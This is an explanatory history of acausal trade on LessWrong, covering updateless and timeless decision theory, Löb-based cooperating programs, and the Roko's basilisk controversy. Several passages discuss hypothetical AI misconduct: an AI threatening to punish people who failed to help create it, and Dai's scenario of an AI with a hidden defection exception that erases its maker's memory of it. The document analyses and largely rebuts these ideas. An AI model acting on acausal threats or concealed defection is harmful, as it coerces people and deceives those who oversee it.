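Nesov replied that utility measures how good the whole outcome is by an agent's standards, so it has no location and nobody has to receive or use it. People already care about what happens where they are not present. For example, nobody would accept a penny a day for life on condition that everyone else suffered eternal torture after his own death. The participant countered with a pleasure that mattered to him only if he was alive to enjoy it. He then withdrew the objection, saying that he had confused utility with the act that produces it.

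He may have conceded too soon. Nesov's example shows that people care about times when they will be absent, but those times will still be real, and someone can care about them without caring about a world that never exists. If only one branch of the fork comes about, B never exists, and neither does anything it would have done for A. Nesov acknowledged that some agents might place no value on events in such worlds, in which case A could do nothing for B and the argument would not apply. A paperclip maximiser that counts only actual paperclips is one such agent. The objection is much weaker if both branches exist, as they would in a quantum multiverse.

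### A request for mathematics

One participant complained that the whole discussion rested on confusing two simple problems. In both, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and printing 0 has no effect. In the first problem, printing 1 loses you $100. In the second, printing 1 either gains you $10,000 or loses you $100, with equal probability. You should obviously print 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Nesov and Yudkowsky, he said, seemed to be looking for one program that was best in both. He asked for a mathematical problem of this kind in which their theories had any nontrivial use.

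He had also argued that the best program to write after the toss keeps the $100 and then, if more such offers seem likely, makes itself trustworthy for the future. Nesov answered that any program you could write after the toss is one you could have written before it, as an instruction for what to do if the coin lands tails. On this view you are always carrying out a policy, even if you never consciously chose one, and the second problem correctly describes your situation. The argument shows that you can describe any choice as part of a policy, but not that you should judge the policy by the odds before the toss.

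Nesov said that the mathematics was still in progress and that he would have written it up if he could state everything clearly. Dai published a more formal theory that August.

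## How updateless decision theory supports acausal trade, 2009 to 2014

Dai posted the theory later known as updateless decision theory (UDT) on 13 August 2009, under the title *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky had been mentioning his own timeless decision theory (TDT) for some time without publishing it. Dai saw little hope of it being published soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some of his own.

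### Choosing the output of a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the part of an AI that makes its decisions, a program called S. S takes an input, X, which is a string of bits containing all the AI's memories and observations, and outputs a decision, Y. Dai then asks how S should choose Y.

Dai answers that S should compare the consequences of each output it might give. Some are easy to trace, as when another program calls S as a subroutine with input X, receives Y and proceeds accordingly. Less directly, S's output can affect a program that doesn't contain S. The program may have a differently written subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output, so the output of S determines what the subroutine returns. Dai calls such effects logical consequences, and they can include the forecast of a predictor that has modelled the AI.

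He treats the physical world as one more program, which calls S wherever the AI has a decision to make. S then decides as follows:

1. It starts from a list of world programs that it cares about, any of which might be the real world.
2. It considers possible histories. A history, *E*, describes how every program on the list runs, and a utility function, *U*, gives the value of each history.
3. For each output Y, it estimates how probable each history would be if it returned Y on input X.
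4. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that history, adds up the results, and returns the output with the highest total.

Dai had sketched a similar procedure in his 2006 message about mathematical structures. In the new version, uncertainty enters explicitly at the third step, but Dai did not explain how to quantify it. S can rarely work out exactly how a whole world would run, so he assumed that it has a "mathematical intuition" that somehow supplies the probabilities. He described this as an open problem. Another open problem was how to translate what people want from the physical world into preferences about programs.

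### Evidence without updating

S pays in counterfactual mugging because it never revises the weights of the world programs in response to X. The outcome in which Omega would have paid out keeps its weight of one half, so paying still has an expected value of $4,950, provided the mathematical intuition links S's output to Omega's prediction.

S still uses evidence, because it can give a different output for each input. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before someone draws each ball, the AI must state the probability that it will be red, and it scores best on average if its probabilities match the true frequencies. Its best first answer is 5/10. If the first ball is red, its best second answer is 4/9, as it would be for an ordinary reasoner. S finds this answer by calculating which response to the input "red" would score best across all the possible orders of drawing.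 Orders that begin with a white ball never produce that input, so they don't affect the choice.

Yudkowsky found a case with much stranger results. Someone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, an astronomical number of copies of you wake up in green rooms and just one in a red room. You find yourself in a red room. If you think of yourself as a random draw from the copies in your world, you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails, but an updateless agent acts as if the odds were still even. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite", but he thought agents might be forced to accept it, because an agent that expects to face counterfactual muggings would want to be updateless.

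Dai credited Nesov with the solution to counterfactual mugging. Drescher pointed out in the same discussion that *Good and Real* contains a similar case, in which he argues for leaving the $1,000 behind even when the large box is empty. He too had used the odds from before the random event.

The weights in Dai's theory date from when someone wrote S. This settles how far back an updateless agent should go, but it makes a lot depend on the designer. If the makers of a paperclip maximiser had it care only about the world in which they launched it, its list would contain no friendly AI to trade with. Dai suggested that the default list should contain every mathematical structure, since the physicist Max Tegmark might be right that all of them exist. The list would then include every possible trading partner.

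### How timeless decision theory differs

Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on finding what he considered the key insight of TDT, which is to decide as though choosing the output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky represented this output as an extra node in a causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast depend on this node, so an agent that treats itself as setting the node takes one box.

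A TDT agent updates on what it has observed before making this calculation. It can therefore take one box when the contents are hidden, but in counterfactual mugging it already knows that it has lost the coin toss. Yudkowsky wrote that he still did not know how to handle this problem and that it was outside the class of problems his theory covered.

Whether this matters for acausal trade depends on whether the partner exists. If both branches of Nesov's fork are real and A cares about both, A still has a reason to serve B after learning which branch it is in, because B exists in the other. TDT may then be enough. If only one branch comes about, an agent that updates will drop B from its calculations once it learns which one. A UDT agent continues to consider B, which makes trade conceivable even with partners who never existed.

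### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a fault in his theory and fixed it in a post called "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy". In his example, Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

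When the original S receives the input "1", it considers what would follow if it returned A. This depends on what it returns on the input "2", which it does not know. If it reasons that its copy thinks as it does, it may conclude that the copy will also choose A, and likewise for B, so neither option looks good. S would get the right answer if its mathematical intuition happened to predict the opposite choice from the other copy, but the theory gives it no reason to predict this.

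Dai fixed the problem by having S choose a policy before it reads its input. A policy assigns an output to every possible input, and in this case there are only four policies.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two of the policies are equally good, so S also needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Both copies then choose the same policy, and each carries out its own part. Unlike the copies in Dai's earlier examples, which could do well by acting alike, these two have to act differently, as the parties to most trades do.

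McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the repaired version formally. Let *f* be a policy, or input-output map, and let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to history *E* if S implements *f*. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over all the histories *E*. S finds the policy *f*\* for which this sum is highest, and on receiving any input X it returns *f*\*(X). In words, it chooses the policy that would make the worlds it cares about go best on average, and then looks up what the policy prescribes for its situation.

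### Two agents with different goals

The two copies have the same preferences and run the same program, so one calculation fixes what both of them do. The formula says less about agents who want different things. In Nesov's fork, a coin toss decides whether A or B comes about, and each can produce either 1 unit of what it wants itself or 10 units of what the other wants. A can choose a policy only for itself. Let

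- *t* be A's probability that B would serve A if A's policy is to serve B, and
- *s* be A's probability that B would serve A if A's policy is to serve itself.

A policy of serving B is worth 0.5 × 10*t*, or 5*t*. A policy of serving itself is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10*s*, or 0.5 + 5*s*. Serving B is therefore better only if

*t* − *s* > 0.1.

A's choice depends only on how much more likely B is to serve A if A's policy is to serve B. If A is 95 percent sure that B will serve it whatever A's policy is, serving B is worth 4.75 and serving itself is worth 5.25, so A should serve itself. But if B would never serve an A that serves itself, and has a 15 percent chance of serving one that serves B, A should serve B, since 0.75 is more than 0.5. Yudkowsky gave much the same rule for TDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A TDT agent cooperates if and only if choosing to cooperate raises the probability that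 the other player cooperates by enough, given the payoffs.

UDT therefore removes one of the two obstacles to trade across the fork. A still cares about B's branch after learning that it is in its own. But the theory does not make *t* larger than *s*, because both numbers come from the mathematical intuition. If A's intuition treats B's policy as independent of its own, A will never trade, even if it follows the formula exactly.

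The link is easiest to find if A and B run the same code except for the line that states their goals, like the two AIs in *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*. A can then treat itself as choosing the output of the shared code, which could be "serve the other". With an alien partner, A has much less information for finding a link. One participant in Dai's thread argued that just knowing another player exists creates some logical dependence between the two, but admitted that how to use so little dependence was a separate question.

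Even a strong link would not determine the terms of the trade. If A can devote any share of its branch to B, it has a separate policy for each share and needs to know how B's policy would change with each one. One participant asked Yudkowsky how to calculate the outcome of a lopsided game between two TDT agents in which one player's payoffs were in human lives and the other's were in paperclips. Nesov doubted that the theory would recommend full cooperation even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players could also agree that one of them may sometimes defect. He did not know how to solve this bargaining problem.

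### Two AIs with hidden code

Dai himself doubted that agents who could not see each other's code would cooperate. He imagined Omega asking two skilled people to each design an AI. Each AI would first face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging alone. The two AIs would then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with their code hidden. Each designer's reward would be their AI's total score.

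Dai thought that both designers would make their AIs defect in the last game, even if they had to add a special exception to the code, because no AI could see the exception and the designers' own decisions were independent. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was applying one argument to both designers while calling their decisions independent. If the argument shows what it is smart to do, he said, all smart designers will follow it, so their decisions are logically dependent. He added that a TDT agent needs no exception. If it thinks the other designer has probably added one, it will expect defection and defect too.

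Dai then supposed that Yudkowsky had convinced everyone else. Dai would pretend to agree, build an AI that was the same as theirs except that it defected, and have it alter his memory so that no evidence remained. His AI would beat all the others. Yudkowsky answered that this could work only while it was rare. If enough designers did it, TDT agents would start defecting against each other, which would protect them from exploitation but end their cooperation.

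Dai also considered an AI that meets an alien AI and knows nothing about the other's makers. It would have to estimate what share of AI builders in the universe use something like TDT. He thought evolution was unlikely to produce such builders, so the share was probably low and the AI would probably defect. The share needed to justify trade depends on the payoffs. Suppose that in the fork a share *r* of possible partners choose as A does, and the rest serve themselves regardless. Then *t* − *s* equals *r*, and A should trade if *r* is above 10 percent. If B could produce 100 units for A instead of 10, the threshold would be 1 percent.

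Yudkowsky expected the share to be higher, because AIs that start with other theories may rewrite themselves. But he conceded that a causal decision theorist would change only how it deals with agents who see its code after the rewrite. An isolated partner has only estimates about the general population of agents, which Yudkowsky counted as knowledge from before the rewrite. The rewrite, like other precommitments, therefore gives a causal decision theorist no reason to trade with a partner beyond its light cone.

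Yudkowsky also argued that Dai was already predicting other agents' code whenever he predicted that they would defect. If we watched three encounters between alien AIs and both sides cooperated each time, we would expect cooperation in the fourth, even though nothing physical connects it to the first three. Yudkowsky thought that the correlation between the encounters could only be logical, like the correlation between the answers people get when they factorise the same number in galaxies that cannot affect each other.

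The argument shows that A can learn something about isolated strangers by studying how minds work, but not that A's choice makes a difference to theirs, because a general tendency to cooperate would raise *t* and *s* equally. To trade, A must think that its own deliberation is still a sample of that tendency while it considers cheating. Dai suspected that only agents in real doubt about which theory to adopt would be correlated in this way, and that there might be few of them.

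### Knowing too much about a partner

Drescher's agent-simulates-predictor problem, which appeared on LessWrong in May 2011, shows that the link can also disappear when an agent knows its partner too well. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it in full. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions.

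The agent runs the simulation and learns the predictor's forecast. It now assigns that forecast a probability of 1 whichever output it considers, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating it, and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent that could not run the simulation might have got the million.

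In terms of the fork, an A that first works out exactly what B will do has made *t* and *s* equal, and will serve itself. If B can tell that A is this sort of agent, B will not serve A either. A very capable civilisation could therefore be a worse trading partner than a less capable one, unless it settled its policy before studying its partners closely. Nesov similarly suggested that the agent in Drescher's problem could decide quickly, with a small part of its resources, so that the predictor had a chance to work out what it would do, but nobody had a general rule for when to stop thinking.

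### Proofs in place of intuition

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, tried to replace the mathematical intuition with something a computer could run. His August 2010 post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes an agent that can read its own code and the code of its world. The agent searches all proofs up to some length for statements of the form "if I do this, my utility will be that", and performs the act with the highest utility it has found. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove from the world's code alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one box.

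A deterministic agent will perform only one of these acts, which creates a problem. If it is going to take one box, then "I take both boxes" is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything. The agent might therefore seem able to prove that taking both boxes would yield a trillion dollars. Slepnev answers that it will never find such a proof as long as its proof system proves only truths. If it did find one, it would act on it by taking both boxes and would get only $1,000, so the statement it had proved would be false.

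One commenter showed that this safeguard fails if the agent uses probabilities. Suppose a world pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. The agent's intuition assigns a probability of almost 1 to both "if I return 1, I get 1" and "if I return 2, I get 5". The agent therefore returns 2, which makes both statements true, the first only because its condition is false. An intuition can thus lead to the worst choice even when every statement it rates as almost certain is true. This is a serious problem for acausal traders because they have only estimates to rely on.

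Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call suppositions of this kind counterpossibles because they involve reasoning about what would follow from something logically impossible. They discuss one approach that uses graphs, as TDT does, and another that searches for proofs, and conclude that there is no satisfactory theory yet. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same complaint about functional decision theory, a later relative of TDT and UDT. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output, but do not explain how to calculate what would then be probable.

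Slepnev warned that an agent would "fail miserably" if it tried to reason about another agent in this way. Shortly before, he had found a different way to use proofs that did work with two players. In *AI cooperation in practice*, two programs have access to their own and each other's code. Each looks for a proof that both will return the same answer, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. This was his version of Yudkowsky's idea that an agent should cooperate if and only if it expects the other's choice to match its own. Slepnev thought the programs would cooperate even if different civilisations had written them, though he had been studying the relevant logic for only four days.

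### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues developed this idea in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their simplest program, FairBot, reads the other player's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects.

Barasz and colleagues prove that two FairBots cooperate when they play each other, a result they credit to Slepnev. Mutual defection may also seem possible, since both could search and find no proof about the other. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to any formal system that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P.

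Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. This is clear from the code, so the system can prove it.
2. Suppose there were a proof of P. It would immediately give a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and a proof that the second does.
3. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and cooperate, which would make P true. So if P is provable, P is true.
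4. The system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
5. Since a proof of P exists, both FairBots find what they are looking for and cooperate.

The fourth step relies on Löb's proof, which uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P is true." Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and by combining the two it can prove P. By step 3, P is then true. We have now shown that if L is provable, P is true. This is L itself, so we have proved L, and P follows.

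The result depends on which proof the programs search for. If each program defected when it found a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, both would defect by the same argument.

FairBot never cooperates with a player that defects against it, assuming that the axioms of arithmetic prove only truths. Unlike Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages and with some that use a different proof system. The theorem also holds for programs that search only for proofs up to some large maximum length, and Andrew Critch later proved a general version for agents with limited computing power.

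The proofs are still far too long to find by blind search. Slepnev guessed that his programs would need a proof of length 10,000 or so, which means trying about 2^10,000 candidates. A commenter estimated that a home computer could manage a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe about 500. In practice, people who write such programs often use cruder methods. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), podcast host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entries just checked whether the other program contained a string that stood for a promise to cooperate. He thought this did not quite make sense, but could be better than nothing for a program that had little time to analyse its opponent.

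FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it would do better to defect. In the fork, this program is the partner for whom *t* and *s* are equal. Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot's cooperation here as a fault. They compare such a partner to a cold virus, which could mutate into something much worse but almost certainly will not. Nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other player will cooperate with it and that the other player would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof is allowed to use slightly stronger axioms than the first, and without them PrudentBot could not cooperate with a copy of itself. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and exploits unconditional cooperators.

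No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes a particular feature of its code. One example in the paper cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with an unconditional defector, which PrudentBot avoids doing. Barasz and colleagues do not expect to meet such programs often, but an acausal trader guessing at its partners has to decide how much weight to give them.

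### Partners whose code nobody can read

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet." They wrote that the most artificial feature of their set-up is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. Isolated agents cannot exchange anything. A can guess B's program and prove how the guessed program would behave. But if B's makers added a hidden exception of the kind Dai described, A would be wrong about B even though its proof about the guessed program was correct.

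A would have to turn such proofs into probabilities. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is a program that serves A only if it finds a proof that A would serve it, and that any other sort of B would ignore A's policy. Suppose also that a B of the first sort has a 30 percent chance of having a description of A accurate enough to find the proof. Serving B then raises the chance that B serves A by 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points, just short of the 10 that the fork requires. If B could produce 20 units for A instead of 10, the threshold would be 5 points and A should serve B. Löb's theorem shows what two programs will do once each has the other's code, but it doesn't help A estimate either of the 30 percent probabilities.

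Barasz and colleagues listed two relevant open problems: how to move from proofs to probabilities, and what to do in games with several outcomes that both players could accept. FairBot can search for a proof of cooperation because only one action in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as cooperation. A civilisation that wants forests and one that wants music could help each other in many ways and to many extents, and each would have to know which of these the other was trying to prove. In such games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original problem into a bargaining problem, which the paper does not solve.

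## The name, the Roko controversy and the wiki article, 2010 to 2012

By the time Dai repaired his theory in February 2010, people on LessWrong had been discussing trade between possible worlds for eight months but had not settled on a name for it. Dai wrote of a "global trade" among agents. Nesov described an unfriendly AI as a "counterfactual trading partner" for the friendly AI that people might have built instead. He argued that an unfriendly AI would serve human values better than a disaster that left no AI, because only an AI could take part in the trade.

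### The phrase "acausal trade"

The word "acausal" was already in use, notably by Drescher, but the phrase "acausal trade" is harder to trace. The earliest use found in a brief search of dated LessWrong comments is from 24 July 2010, when Yudkowsky used the phrase twice in an angry reply to a user called Roko. The date comes from the bibliography of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article that treats such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion.

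Yudkowsky may not have coined the phrase "acausal trade." He did not explain it, so he probably expected his readers to understand it, and he wrote of "this acausal trade" as if it were already under discussion. Earlier uses could be in the private mailing lists used by people who worked on decision theory, or in the post he was answering, which he deleted.

### Roko's post

Roko had published his post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", the day before. Part of it used Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's own proposal that a superintelligent AI should aim at what he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

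The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, has a copy of the wiki's account of the affair. As reported there, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI that pursued CEV would want to come into existence as soon as possible, because of all the good it could do.
2. It could not cause anyone in 2010 to do anything. But if it were an "acausal decision-maker", it might have a policy of punishing people who had known about risks to humanity's survival and had not given all their disposable income to reduce them.
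3. People who foresaw this policy would give more, which would make the AI more likely to come about.
4. The AI would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, because they were the most likely to have modelled its reasoning.

Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put people in danger.

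*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, explains that Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Many later accounts get the purpose of his argument backwards. RationalWiki, a site critical of pseudoscience, introduced it as a version of Pascal's wager that people used to solicit support or donations for work on AI. A commenter had objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob, not donations, to the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would not allow an AI to punish people who were trying to reduce the risks.

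### Promises and threats

Roko's argument is about a threat, but the reasoning is the same as for a trade. Suppose Alice lives before Bob and can leave him something that makes him 10 better off and her 10 worse off. Bob can later make her 15 better off or 15 worse off, and either would leave him 4 worse off. Alice knows how Bob makes decisions, though he does not exist yet.

| | Alice pays | Alice refuses |
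|---|---|---|
| **Bob will do the favour if she pays** | Alice 5, Bob 6 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| **Bob will do the harm if she refuses** | Alice −10, Bob 10 | Alice −15, Bob −4 |

In both rows, paying leaves Alice 5 better off than refusing if she is certain that Bob will follow through, and she should pay only if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Bob is also equally tempted in both rows to do nothing once Alice has chosen, because that would save him 4. An early version of LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk* also linked acausal threats and promises, attributing the ability to carry them out to the same precommitment methods that make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

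If Alice and Bob ignored each other, both would get 0. Compared with that, the promise leaves both better off, while the threat leaves Alice worse off whatever she does, so only the promise is a trade in the usual sense. Bob also has to give something up when a promise works, but with a threat he does so only when it fails.

### Replies to Roko

The most obvious reply is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. By the time it exists, people have already donated or not, and punishing them uses resources without changing that. A causal decision theorist will find this conclusive. Yudkowsky gave the same reply on Reddit in 2014, but pointed out that most arguments against mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma also count against this reply. A believer in acausal trade cannot rely on the reply, because a distant partner also has nothing to gain by keeping its side of a bargain.

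One reader asked why the argument needed acausal reasoning. If you expect somebody to build an AI that rewards its builders and punishes everyone else, you have an ordinary reason to help build it. The AI would carry out the punishments because its makers designed it to. The reader saw no strong reason to think anyone would build such an AI.

Another reply is that Alice can refuse to give in to threats. If she always refuses, Bob loses 4 by threatening her and gains nothing, so he will leave her alone if he can predict her refusal. She then gets 0 instead of −10, and can still accept promises and get 5. Yudkowsky had this in mind in July 2010 when he wrote of an "obvious equilibrium" in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He acknowledged that nobody could yet prove this formally, and that a proof would require a better version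 of timeless decision theory.

Refusing to respond to blackmail requires telling a threat from an offer. Suppose Bob normally does everyone a favour, but says he will withhold it from Alice unless she pays. This is a threat if the default is what he normally does, and an offer if the default is that he does nothing. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Nesov objected that people who say "don't respond to blackmail" leave most of the problem to their intuitions about which cases are blackmail and which are trade. He tentatively suggested that the default might be the situation in which agents use less of what they control as a means to other ends, but said he could not see this clearly.

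Another participant proposed defining the default as what the players would do if they gave no weight to later rewards or punishments. The participant suspected that people wanted a definition that would make resisting blackmail rational, and doubted that the universe was "so accomodating".

Stuart Armstrong's *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, from July 2013, gives the example of an agent who agrees to make another a car for £100, under a contract that does not mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint £150, and the buyer much prefers black, so neither thought the colour worth specifying. The maker then asks for another £20 not to paint the car green. This looks like blackmail, since the maker would lose £149 by carrying out the threat, but the contract allows either colour. The default here comes from what both sides assumed, and two agents who have never had any contact may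 assume very different things.

### What each side would have to know

Yudkowsky also gave a reply in his 2014 comments that does not depend on what counts as blackmail. An AI that wanted to influence people in its past would most like them to believe its threat and then not have to carry it out. It has a reason to punish people only if they can tell an AI that would carry out the threat from one that would not.

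In the example, let *a* be the probability that Alice pays if Bob would really harm her for refusing, and *b* the probability that she pays if he would not. A policy of harming her for refusing is worth 10*a* − 4(1 − *a*) to Bob, and a policy of leaving her alone is worth 10*b*. If Alice cannot tell which policy Bob has, *a* equals *b*, and the policy of harming her is worth less to him unless she is certain to pay. Even if she would never pay a harmless Bob, the threat is worth making only if *a* is more than 4/14, or about 29 percent.

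Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough about a future AI to put themselves in Alice's position. He also thought they had no reason to try, because the knowledge would only give the AI a motive to hurt them. For the same reason, he had told Roko's readers in 2010 not to think in detail about distant blackmailers.

This reply seems the strongest, since it works even if the AI uses an updateless theory. But it applies equally to promises. A policy of keeping his promise is worth 6*a* to Bob and a policy of breaking it is worth 10*b*, where *a* is now the probability that Alice pays if he has the first policy and *b* is the probability that she pays if he has the second. If she cannot tell which policy he has, *a* equals *b* and Bob does better by breaking his promise. People who dismiss the basilisk for this reason should also doubt that they can trade with future AIs today, although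 someone hoping for a trade at least has a motive to learn more.

Yudkowsky also denied that a friendly AI would torture anyone for failing to help create it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as putting the probability at about zero and saying he would build a different AI if he expected a design to do this. This is close in practice to Roko's conclusion that the design should change, but they disagreed about whether an AI that pursued CEV would make such threats. When Yudkowsky repeated on LessWrong that Roko had been wrong, one participant asked whether he had an unpublished theory that proved it, or would reject any theory with such an unpleasant consequence.

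### The ban and its effects

In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was already having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the forum for several years.

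Many people took this as a sign that he believed the argument. He later wrote that Roko's version had seemed obviously wrong to him, but he thought some possible variants could be dangerous. He had been shocked that somebody who thought they had found an idea that would get people tortured would immediately publish it. He also said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and called removing the post "a huge mistake".

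People kept arguing about the episode despite the ban, including in a December 2010 LessWrong thread on an unrelated subject, *Best career models for doing research?* One defender of the deletion said that a post was almost certainly not worth keeping if it increased the chance of an AI going wrong by even a trillionth of a percent. Another participant answered that nobody could estimate such an effect, or even tell whether it was positive or negative, and that deleting posts might itself do harm by making the forum's members look like "paranoid nutjobs". A third said they had kept copies of all the deleted comments.

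Abstract work on the theory also continued despite the ban. Nesov moved part of the December discussion into his post on blackmail, where he asked people not to mention powerful AIs. LessWrong's index *Blackmail / Extortion* lists 142 comments on the post. Armstrong's thread about threats appeared two and a half years later, and Joshua Fox started the wiki article on acausal trade in March 2012. However, the ban made it hard to explain publicly what was wrong with Roko's version of the theory.

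The ban attracted attention outside the forum. Within a few months, an anonymous editor had added a claim to RationalWiki that LessWrong's leading members believed merely knowing about the idea made it more likely to come true. This grew into a separate article, which remained the main source on the affair for several years. In July 2014, the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it in November. The *Slate* article said that at least some LessWrong members believed all the premises, but the only evidence the article's critics could find for this was the moderation itself. The writer Gwern, a regular on the forum, reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

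The ban failed to keep the idea quiet and probably helped spread it, because much of the outside coverage was about the ban. One LessWrong commenter warned against concluding that censorship usually backfires, since nobody hears about the cases in which it works. LessWrong allowed discussion of the topic again by the time *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* appeared, some time after the *Slate* article.

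### Fox's wiki article

A reference on the EA Forum dates the first version of the LessWrong wiki's article on acausal trade to 12 March 2012. Fox did most of the work, and Nesov, Gwern and others made changes. Editing continued for years, so some of the current wording was added after 2012, including the references to functional decision theory.

Fox presents acausal trade as a step beyond Hofstadter and Drescher, who had relied on agents being alike. The agents in his article can have different goals and different kinds of minds, and neither needs to know whether the other exists. Nesov's thread had already covered partners with different goals, but Fox stated the idea in general terms and put more emphasis on partners whose existence is only probable.

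Greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so a superintelligence might conclude that there are probably others like it to trade with. It could predict what they will do by working out their source code, simulating or analysing them, or using itself as a model if they are similar. Fox also describes a less demanding method, in which the agent knows only that the other is good at achieving its goal and can use resources to do so. He argues that if one such agent could do best by defecting, so could the other, and both would then do worse than if they had cooperated.

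This last argument repeats Hofstadter's, and it requires the similarity between agents that Fox said was unnecessary. The agents must reason about trade in the same way, even if they want different things.

### An example with time and space

In Fox's example, an agent with goal T gets the most value from time, and an agent with goal S from space. Neither knows beforehand whether it will be in a universe with plenty of time or one with plenty of space. An agent with goal T in a universe full of space can do little for itself, but it can do a lot for S by running the S agent's program there.

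Fox gives no numbers. Suppose that each agent has its own universe, that both kinds of universe are equally likely, and that the two are independent. An agent can produce 10 units of value for the goal that suits its universe, or 1 unit for the other goal. The table shows each arrangement's expected value for T.

| | From T's own universe | From S's universe | Total for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each agent serves its own goal** | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
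| **Each serves the goal that suits its universe** | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 |

The totals for S are the same. Each agent gives up only 0.5 on average and gets 5 in return, because it sacrifices only in the universe where it could have done little for itself.

Now suppose that T's agent is not sure S's agent exists. Let *e* be the probability that it does, and let *d* be how much more likely it is to trade, if it exists, when T's agent has a policy of trading. The policy then costs 0.5 and gains 5 × *e* × *d*, so it is worth having if

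*e* × *d* > 0.1.

If S's agent has a 50 percent chance of existing, *d* must exceed 20 percentage points. If it has only a 5 percent chance, trading is not worthwhile however closely the two choices are linked. If the suitable goal yielded 100 units instead of 10, *e* × *d* would only need to exceed 0.01. So partners that may not exist are still worth considering if they could do enough good.

The example also shows that when an agent decides can affect whether it trades, even if both universes are real. Once T's agent knows that it is in a universe full of space, it gives up a full unit by trading, and its expected gain is still 5 × *e* × *d*, so it needs *e* × *d* to be more than 0.2. If *e* × *d* is between 0.1 and 0.2, an updateless agent will trade, but an agent that decides after learning which universe it is in will not.

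Fox treats the problem as a search through all possible programs for the one that would achieve the most for T. He says trade will occur because both sides do best with programs that trade. This is not always true because, as in Nesov's fork, the best program for T never trades if *d* is zero.

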